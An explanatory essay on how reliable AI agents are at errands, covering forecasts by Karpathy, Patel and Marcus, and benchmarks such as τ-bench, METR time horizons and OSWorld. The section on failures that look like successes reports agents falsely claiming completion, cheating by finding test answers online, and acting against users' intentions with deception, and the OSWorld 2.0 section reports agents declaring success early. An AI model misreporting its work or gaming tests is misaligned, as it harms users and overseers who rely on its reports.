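Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since." *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he had more or less stopped writing code himself by March.

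The podcast host Wiblin (2026) describes this as a complete reversal, which is true for programming, the subject of the February post. But a programmer's experience with code does not settle Karpathy's doubts about a general digital employee.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, which sells agents. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training models. His praise since then comes from someone with a stake in the product, but he made the remarks about December and his own coding habits before he joined.

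In October 2026 Karpathy published rough estimates of how many people use language models at each level. About six billion people have barely used one, and one to two billion occasionally use free chatbots. Some 20 million use the best commercial models intensively for technical work, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the labs. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, a Chinese report on the post, lists occasionally having an agent book a flight as a habit of light users. Karpathy wrote that AI "looks like a derpy chatbot" to the general public, while a few professionals see "the curve going vertical."

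The software developer Martin Fowler (2026) quotes that passage in *Fragments* and adds that he uses free chatbots to understand how most people see AI. He finds them useful most of the time, but so unreliable that much of the benefit disappears. A year after the interview, Karpathy was far more optimistic about what programmers could do with AI, but his account of ordinary users was still fairly close to the slow forecast.

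### Patel's tax return

Patel had made a more precise forecast in June 2025, when he said he would take a 50/50 bet on 2028 as the year AI can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to collect receipts from various websites, notice what is missing, email people for invoices, fill out the form and send it to the IRS.

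He disagreed with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had told him to expect much the same by the end of 2026. In their version, the agent would ask the user to approve borderline decisions.

Patel gave three reasons for betting against them:

1. Feedback is slow. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, and processing screenshots makes each attempt more expensive.
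2. Data is scarce. The internet supplied an enormous amount of text for training language models, but nothing comparable exists for people operating software.
3. Simple ideas take a long time to work. Patel counts two years from GPT-4 to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, although the underlying idea was just to train a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers.

Patel based the date on an analogy with writing, which he thought had been about as advanced with GPT-2 as computer use was in 2025. He thought that doing taxes would require the equivalent of GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. That would suggest 2029, though he noted that the field now has more computing power and researchers. One interval in the development of a different skill is weak evidence for a date. His point about scarce data was stronger in June, but OSWorld scores rose so much in the following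 months that the scarcity evidently did not hold back simple computer tasks for long.

A tax return is still an excellent test. Ordinary tax software can already do the sums, so an agent would have to do the tedious part that people most want to delegate. It would have to handle email, unfamiliar websites and other people's delays, and make small judgments about what counts as a business expense. One missing invoice can make the total wrong. The agent would also need access to private accounts, and it would produce a document that an expert can check. Patel did not specify who would judge the result, which matters because some errors are found only in an audit years later. An accountant could prepare the same return separately and compare the two.

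Patel forecast that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person in 2032, four years after it could do taxes. He evidently thinks an agent can do a tax return without this ability, even though his main complaint about language models is that they lack it.

In the comments, an *AI 2027* co-author largely accepted the forecast date for taxes but expected humanlike learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the more basic problem on most useful tasks is that agents get confused or act incompetently. Greenblatt's explanation fits errands better, since the agent that spent fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu was struggling with a step that doesn't require six months' experience of a user's tastes.

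The commentator Zvi made a different objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that people would build around what models can do instead of waiting for them to fit into jobs designed for humans. A business could have its suppliers send every invoice to one address in one format. The agent would then spend much less time chasing invoices, although this would be an easier test than Patel's.

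In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) says he is "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term." He points out that AI companies were training skills into models in advance, and that a supply chain of firms was building practice environments for tasks like navigating a browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would make little sense if models were about to learn as people do. That is a good argument against humanlike learning arriving soon, but a weaker one against an AI that does taxes, because businesses file similar returns every year and a company could train a model for exactly that.

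The deadline for the Anthropic researchers' forecast is less than four weeks away. The forecast looks unlikely to come true in the sense they described, because the best model on ShellBench still fails more than a third of tasks that include reconciling expenses. Patel's date is still at least a year away.

### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made a shorter-range forecast on 1 January 2025. In *Review of past predictions*, he predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

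With five months of the year left, Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, judged that the forecast was coming true. He cited a test by Penrose in which AI kept track of account balances using a year of real business data, and its errors built up. He also cited failure rates of 70% on some tasks in AgentCompany, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. Marcus argued that an agent takes many steps and can go wrong at each one. The Penrose test came before ChatGPT agent, as he acknowledged, so it was not evidence about the newest product.

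At the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one about agents. He was grading himself, and "far from reliable" has no threshold, but a fair judge would be unlikely to mark the prediction wrong on errands. His exception for narrow uses allowed for some success with coding agents, but he barely needed it, because by Karpathy's account even those did not really work until December 2025.

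Marcus made no prediction about agents in his list for 2026. His closest forecast to everyday chores is that household robots will be "all demo and very little product." He also rules out artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027, but an agent could handle many errands without matching people at everything. His good record on agents covers only 2025, before coding agents made the question harder in 2026.

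Marcus's successful forecast also doesn't confirm his explanation. He doubts that language models can ever be the basis for reliable agents, although he expects agents of some kind to become one of the greatest time-savers in history. He would predict an unreliable product in 2025, but so would Karpathy, who thought the problems could be solved with more work.

### Whether coding predicts errands

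The best reply to all three forecasters is that coding agents improved much faster than the forecasters led people to expect. In October 2025, Karpathy said that models were bad at writing code nobody had written before, and gave this as a reason for his longer timelines. While he was building nanochat, a small and unusual program for training a chatbot, agents had kept trying to replace his custom code with the standard version. Two months later, he was handing most of his programming over to agents.

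Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit under 30%. It also predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at certain software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but these tasks are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas.

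Checking matters so much because of how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model might attempt a math problem hundreds of times. A program compares each answer with the correct one, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Code suits this method because a program can run tests on it. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says this kind of practice requires that the model can start over, make many attempts, and be rewarded for the good ones.

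Returning a jacket to a real shop fails the first two conditions, because there is only one jacket and the refund may take a week. It does much better on the third, since the money either arrives or it doesn't. Developers can get around the first two with imitation shops that they reset after each attempt, as the firms in Patel's supply chain do for browsers and spreadsheets. Many errands, like code, therefore have a result that can be checked, but agents need a realistic imitation of the setting to practice them.

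The test scores from 2025 support this. Scores on OSWorld, which tests agents on a computer desktop, rose by 48 points over the year, while scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose by 26 from a higher starting point. Progress on desktop tasks didn't lag behind coding, as it should have if agents were good at code simply because code is text. A program can check the answers on both tests. Patel's experience is also consistent with this. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated them five out of ten. These jobs involve only text, but no program can tell whether a clip will interest his audience.

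Errands are harder for AI agents to practice when success depends on a person's preferences. A program can check that a table is booked for four people at seven o'clock, but not that the restaurant suits a grandmother who hates noise. Karpathy's November post, reproduced by MarketNews, includes tasks that combine "real-world knowledge, state, context and common sense" among those that lag. In 2026 he added a commercial reason, that AI companies concentrate on coding because it earns more than everyday advice. This incentive could change faster than the technical obstacle, now that companies are selling personal agents.

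Mistakes are also easier to undo in code. Programmers have tools that show every line an agent changed, and they can reject a change before anyone else sees it. Karpathy contrasted this with slides, where no standard tool shows what an agent changed. Mistakes in an email to a landlord are even harder to undo, because the email can't be taken back once it is sent.

Rapid progress in coding is therefore good evidence that agents will soon get much better at returns, standard bookings and forms, because developers can build realistic practice versions of these tasks and check the outcome. It is weaker evidence about errands that depend on taste or other people's cooperation. Patel's tax return contains both kinds of work. A program can check that the receipts add up, but it can't easily tell whether a dinner in March was for business, or how many times to email a supplier before it becomes rude.

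## Doing the same task right every time

Most tests give an agent one attempt at each task and report the average score. A shop that uses an agent for customer service also needs consistency, because customers with the same request expect the same treatment. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore had agents repeat each task and measured how often all attempts at a task succeeded. The researchers worked at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents.

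### A simulated service desk

The test imitates the service desk of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its 115 tasks cover cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information. Seven of the agent's 15 tools change the shop's records.

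Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket and get the money back on a new card, but the policy allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The agent should check who the customer is, find the order, explain the rule, and file the return only if the customer accepts a refund to the original card. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in. The attempt fails if the agent told the customer that the refund was on its way but never filed the return.

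In 2024, agents running on GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks. They had less than a 25% chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts.

Other researchers have since made harder versions. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks where the customer can act as well as the agent, for example by changing a setting on their own phone. The agent has to give good instructions and check whether the customer followed them. Another version, τ-trait, varies the customer's personality and adds telecom and telehealth customer service, for a total of 218 tasks. A score on one version is a poor guide to performance on another, since a patient customer with a simple return is much easier to help than an irritable one with a broken phone.

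Errors in the test caused some of the failures in older results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. When they dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models.

### Two agents with the same average

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance of succeeding k times out of k, and averaged it over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p each time, independently, the chance for that task is p multiplied by itself k times. Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count c successes, and compute:

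> pass^k for one task = (ways to choose k attempts from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k attempts from all n)

For example, if an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 54%.

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of their attempts and still have different pass^8 scores. If one succeeds 90% of the time at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If the other always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

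The second agent might handle every return except those from one shop with an odd form, which its user can do by hand. The first agent's failures follow no such pattern. If it places the same grocery order every week, there is a 57% chance that it will get at least one order wrong within eight weeks, and its user has to check all eight to find any mistakes.

The erratic agent has the advantage that it can succeed by trying again. If a failure is obvious and does no harm, a second attempt raises the erratic agent's success rate from 90% to 99%, while the consistent agent will never manage the tenth task. Programmers can often use this advantage because they can test the code and throw away a bad attempt, but a customer can't simply undo a refund sent to the wrong card.

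Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times at fewer than 2% of the tasks, so most of the variation was between tasks. But mixed results on a third of the tasks are still a problem for someone who wants to stop checking the agent's work.

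### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than an average. Their study first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files.

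The group measured four things:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail a fifth of the time, when data arrives in a different format, or when the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
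- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

For a task with success rate p, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two agents with the same 90% average would score 0.64 and 1.

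Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Rewording a request, such as saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", shouldn't be harder for an agent to handle than a server that has stopped responding.

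The results for predictability were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help the user find the 20% that failed. The separate ability to tell likely successes from likely failures has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models are worse at this than older ones.

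Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations weren't severe. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the consistency formula. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. If it improves until it completes each task half the time, the score drops to 0. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But the newest models' low scores still reflect real inconsistency, because a model that completes most of its tasks can only score low if it succeeds at many tasks on some attempts and fails them on others.

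The study is also fairly small. It used one harness for each test, and another harness might have produced more consistent agents. Each model attempted each of the 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 attempts. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have a 27% chance of completing all 130, so even a perfect record couldn't establish 99% reliability. The 15 models tested also don't include GPT-6 Astra, the best model on ShellBench.

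Reliability matters less when a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. They say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but should not work unsupervised.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 30-step task 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30) and a 318-step task only 4% of the time. Both lengths come from tests of agents on desktop computers. To complete the 318-step task 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.97% of the time (more than three of Karpathy's nines), which means making one mistake in roughly 3,000 steps.

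This is the arithmetic behind Marcus's argument that agents fail because they take many steps. It's correct, but it assumes that no mistake can be undone, and agents often notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong order can close it and open the right one. In τ-bench's shop, a wrong call to any of the eight tools that don't change records does no lasting damage.

Suppose the agent still makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting harm, and the success rate on the 318-step task rises from 4% to 73%. If it repairs 97 out of 100, the rate is about 91%. These figures leave out the extra steps that repairs take. For long tasks, learning to repair mistakes can help as much as learning to avoid them, and it may be easier.

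Mistakes also tend to come in groups. An agent may get a dozen steps wrong because it misread the return policy, or all of them right because it read the policy correctly. The 4% figure comes from treating each step as independent, so it's too low when a few early decisions determine how most later steps go. Trying to fix a mistake doesn't help, though, once the agent has sent an email or paid a stranger.

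### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit of task length, because one agent may need 30 clicks for something that another does with a single command. METR's time horizon instead uses the time a skilled person needs to do the task. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one eight-hour example from Understanding AI, the programmer has to write custom code for graphics chips to use in a program that deals with financial trades. An agent then attempts every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

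> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

These horizons have grown extremely fast. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought this was much too low. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models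 such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time was about seven months when METR introduced the measure in 2025.

The trend is more certain than any one of these values. METR's earlier set of tasks had so few long ones that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of the times for humans to complete them are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, because if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people usually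 differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken is almost unrelated to how hard the task is for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many errands, such as making a return, booking or filling in a form, take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. If these errands resemble METR's software tasks in this respect, how long they take a person is a poor guide to which ones an agent will complete.

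METR's tasks may not resemble everyday tasks much. They come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Its new update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design a test that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

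Faisal also reports an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extending METR's chart would give about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher. This is one investor's calculation, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the calculation were off by a good deal. OpenAI also said that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

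### A half-life for agents

A 50% success rate isn't much use for a task like getting a refund. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to work out the time horizon for higher success rates. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. Radioactive atoms decay at a constant hazard rate like this, so the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

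The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the one for 50%:

> horizon at p = horizon at 50% × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% reliability, this gives 3.2 hours at 80% and about 9 minutes at 99%. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it is less than a minute. An agent that completes a day's work half the time might therefore manage only very short tasks at the reliability people want from a bank transfer.

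If horizons keep growing, though, reliability should follow after a limited delay. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it has to double a little over six times to reach the 50% horizon's current length. When the doubling time was seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be 22 months.

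The model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the figure was about 25%, which was within the margin of error. Ord's model fitted GPT-5 less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, only 18% of its 50% horizon. Ord's formula would have predicted 44 minutes.

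Ord has since dropped the idea that the hazard is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a new analysis of METR's data, which found that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. The analysis used a Weibull curve, a standard formula that lets the hazard rise or fall over time. The hazard is constant if the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on very long tasks than AI models' does.

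A falling hazard makes an agent more reliable on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but less reliable on short ones. The table shows this effect for the agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50%.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Horizon at 90% success | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| Horizon at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
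| Success rate on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |

For GPT-5, the falling-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25 minutes than the half-life model's prediction of 44 minutes.

The 31-second figure is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and in Ord's comparison it makes the 99% horizon 20 times longer, which would turn 31 seconds into about ten minutes. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain." METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench illustrate this problem, since a benchmark can't confirm 99% reliability if more than 1% of its answer key is wrong.

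The falling hazard also doesn't prove that an agent gets more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, because the agent fails the hard ones early and the tasks that remain are mostly ones it can do. GPT-5 got a third of the tasks right every time and a third wrong every time, which suggests that this mixture explains at least some of the effect. Someone who delegated only errands from the reliable third would see far fewer failures than any of these curves predict, but it is difficult to know which errands those are.

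### Failures that look like successes

An agent that fails to get a refund and reports the failure wastes some time, but one that reports success can cost the user the refund. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 errands and reports eight of its ten failures. It also reports 92 successes, of which two are false. Another agent with the same success rate that reports none of its failures will report 100 successes, of which ten are false, so the user has five times as many false successes to find or live with.

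Some false reports are mistakes, such as when an agent clicks a button and doesn't check that the page changed. Others come from cheating, where an agent makes a task look complete by a route it wasn't supposed to take. For example, an agent might find the answers to a test online, which the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination. This makes the agent look more capable than it is, so METR has reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and changes the scores where necessary.

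If runs are independent, an agent that cheats in 1% of them has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, which is about a year's worth for someone who delegates two errands a week. If it cheats in 4% of runs, the chance is over 98%.

Tests can also miss cheating. NIST used software to search records of agents' runs and had people confirm each case, but it warns that some cases may have gone undetected. Nobody has a complete count outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both going beyond the task and some form of deception. No one can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks agents performed in total.

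The safest check doesn't rely on the agent's own report. τ-bench checks the shop's database, and a customer can look for the refund on a bank statement. This works well for money and bookings, which leave a record somewhere else. It works less well for an inbox, where a user who asked for a summary of the important messages would have to read the rest to find out what the agent left out.

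## Operating a desktop computer

τ-bench gives an agent ready-made tools for looking up and changing a shop's records. Most errands come without such tools, so an agent has to use the same programs and websites as a person. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, which a group at the University of Hong Kong and its partners released in April 2024, tests this on a complete computer. Like τ-bench, it judges an agent by the result and ignores what the agent reports.

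### A request, a computer and a check

Each attempt runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the Ubuntu Linux operating system and internet access. The agent receives a written request. In one task, a picture is open in the image editor GIMP, and the user wants the background made green without changing the object in front of it. The agent gets a screenshot or a text description of the screen and replies with short pieces of Python code that move the mouse, click and type.

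When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the computer is in the state the task calls for, regardless of the steps the agent took. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the user wants something the application can't do, and the agent passes those tasks by saying they can't be done.

The green background task takes six actions, the median. Epoch AI estimates that about 12% of tasks need more than 20. People took a median of two minutes per task and completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks. The testers were college students, and some of the programs were probably new to them, although some websites call their score an expert rate. Epoch AI assumes that they failed the other tasks because of unclear requests, broken tasks and a lack of motivation.

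### From 12% to above the human rate

The best model at launch completed 12.24% of the tasks. It mainly struggled to find the right place to click and to understand how the applications worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 14.9% using only screenshots, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% in January 2025, and by the end of that year the best agent scored 72.6%, barely above the students.

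In 2026 the laboratories' own models passed the human rate by a wider margin. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to LLM Stats, and AgentWiki gives 75.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March. R&D World (2026) took later figures from the companies' documents: 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. XLANG Lab's list of verified results, reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), supports these figures, with Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the top agent at 90.2%.

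The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the requests and most of the checking programs. It has since changed another 10% or so of the requests. Such corrections can raise a score even if the agent is no better. For example, an agent that completes 70% of sound tasks scores only 63% if mistakes in the test make a tenth of all tasks impossible, and 70% once those mistakes are fixed. XLANG Lab therefore asks testers to compare OSWorld-Verified results only with each other.

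The human rate has the same problem, since the students attempted the original tasks. If mistakes made a tenth of those impossible, the students completed about 80% of the rest. GPT-5.4's 75% would then be below the human rate, though Fable 5's 85% would still be above it. The mid-2026 models probably do outperform people on OSWorld, but it is uncertain when agents first did so.

### What an OSWorld score measures

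An agent can do many computer-use tasks partly or entirely with typed commands or code instead of clicking through windows and menus. Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks that don't involve Google Drive and found that about 15% require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one task, for example, a user wants to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of code that edit the file.

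Agents with a tool for running code score considerably higher than those that only click and type, so some of the rise in OSWorld scores may reflect better programming. The method hardly matters to someone who wants a spreadsheet finished, but programming helps less with errands on a shop's website, because a customer usually can't fill in a return form by editing a file.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. Some of these errors lower scores. In one task, the user wants to see rental cars for pickup at Boston's airport on certain dates, but the checking program also requires a noon pickup time, which the request doesn't mention. Other errors raise scores. When the user wants to zoom out "a little bit", for example, an agent passes even if it shrinks the spreadsheet to an unreadable 10%. A lead of two or three points near the top is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better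 than another.

Unclear requests are harder to count. One user asks for the "first textbox" on three slides to be aligned, without saying whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too vague to be fair. An agent can't ask which is meant, as an office assistant would, because OSWorld has nobody to answer.

The score also doesn't measure speed. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (*OSWorld-Human*, 2025) found that leading agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes.

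### Workflows that take more than an hour

In June 2026, once scores on the short tasks described above had passed 80%, XLANG Lab released a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It has 108 workflows, such as applying for a visa document, editing a video or preparing purchase orders. Two people estimated how long each workflow would take a skilled person, and the median was about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original test. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the original.

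The test has 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent needs to ask the user something, and a second language model, playing the user, answers from a fixed set of facts.

A checking program compares the final state of each task with a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average. An agent completes a task only if it meets all of them. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, with more for important ones. At release, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and earned a partial score of 49.5%. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it completed.

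One of the tasks is an expense claim for a researcher who attended a conference in San Diego, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the money back for flights, hotels and registration. Yuan and colleagues follow an agent through all 493 steps. It started with the travel policy, which gives a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. Then it opened the emailed receipts. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for tax. The agent had to use the total, $2,353.99.

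The claim form also requires an employee number and a cost center. These weren't in the request or the emails, so the agent found them in an old claim. It checked the flights and stays against the bank's records and wrote a script that assembled three supporting documents. It then filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The claim received a partial score of 0.76. It lost credit for the location used for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments. The agent did most of the work but failed by the stricter measure, which seems fair because an accounts department could well send the claim back for these errors. To catch them first, the researcher would have to check a claim that looks finished.

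### How the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues found that the agents could mostly click and write code well enough. In the expense claim, the agent had read the correct rules hundreds of steps before it broke one. Agents often keep such details only in their chain of thought or in a compressed summary of earlier work, and some are lost by the time the agent fills in the final form.

Agents also missed information that arrived partway through a task. In one task, an accountant wants a purchase-order form filled in according to rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the chat only at the start would follow the old rules and get the form wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a late approval for some software. GPT-5.5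 edited the file behind the spreadsheet directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

One task, a student visa application, tests whether the agent asks or guesses. The student's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the course costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 stopped, asked for a new certificate and checked it before continuing. It still lost some credit because of a fault in the grading software, so the new test has errors too.

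Stopping too soon was another common problem. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label records of the agents' work, and people then checked the labels. In 83% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 80% of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared success before finishing important work or properly checking the result. Less than 7% of the agents' effort went to recovering from and fixing mistakes. More time would not have helped GPT-5.5 much. Only one of its 108 attempts was seriously short of steps or time, and the model completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150 steps or 500.

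Some failures come from the agent loop itself. On an imitation travel site, a drifting advertisement covers the hotels. A person would close it without thinking, but by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and tried to click the close button, the button has moved.

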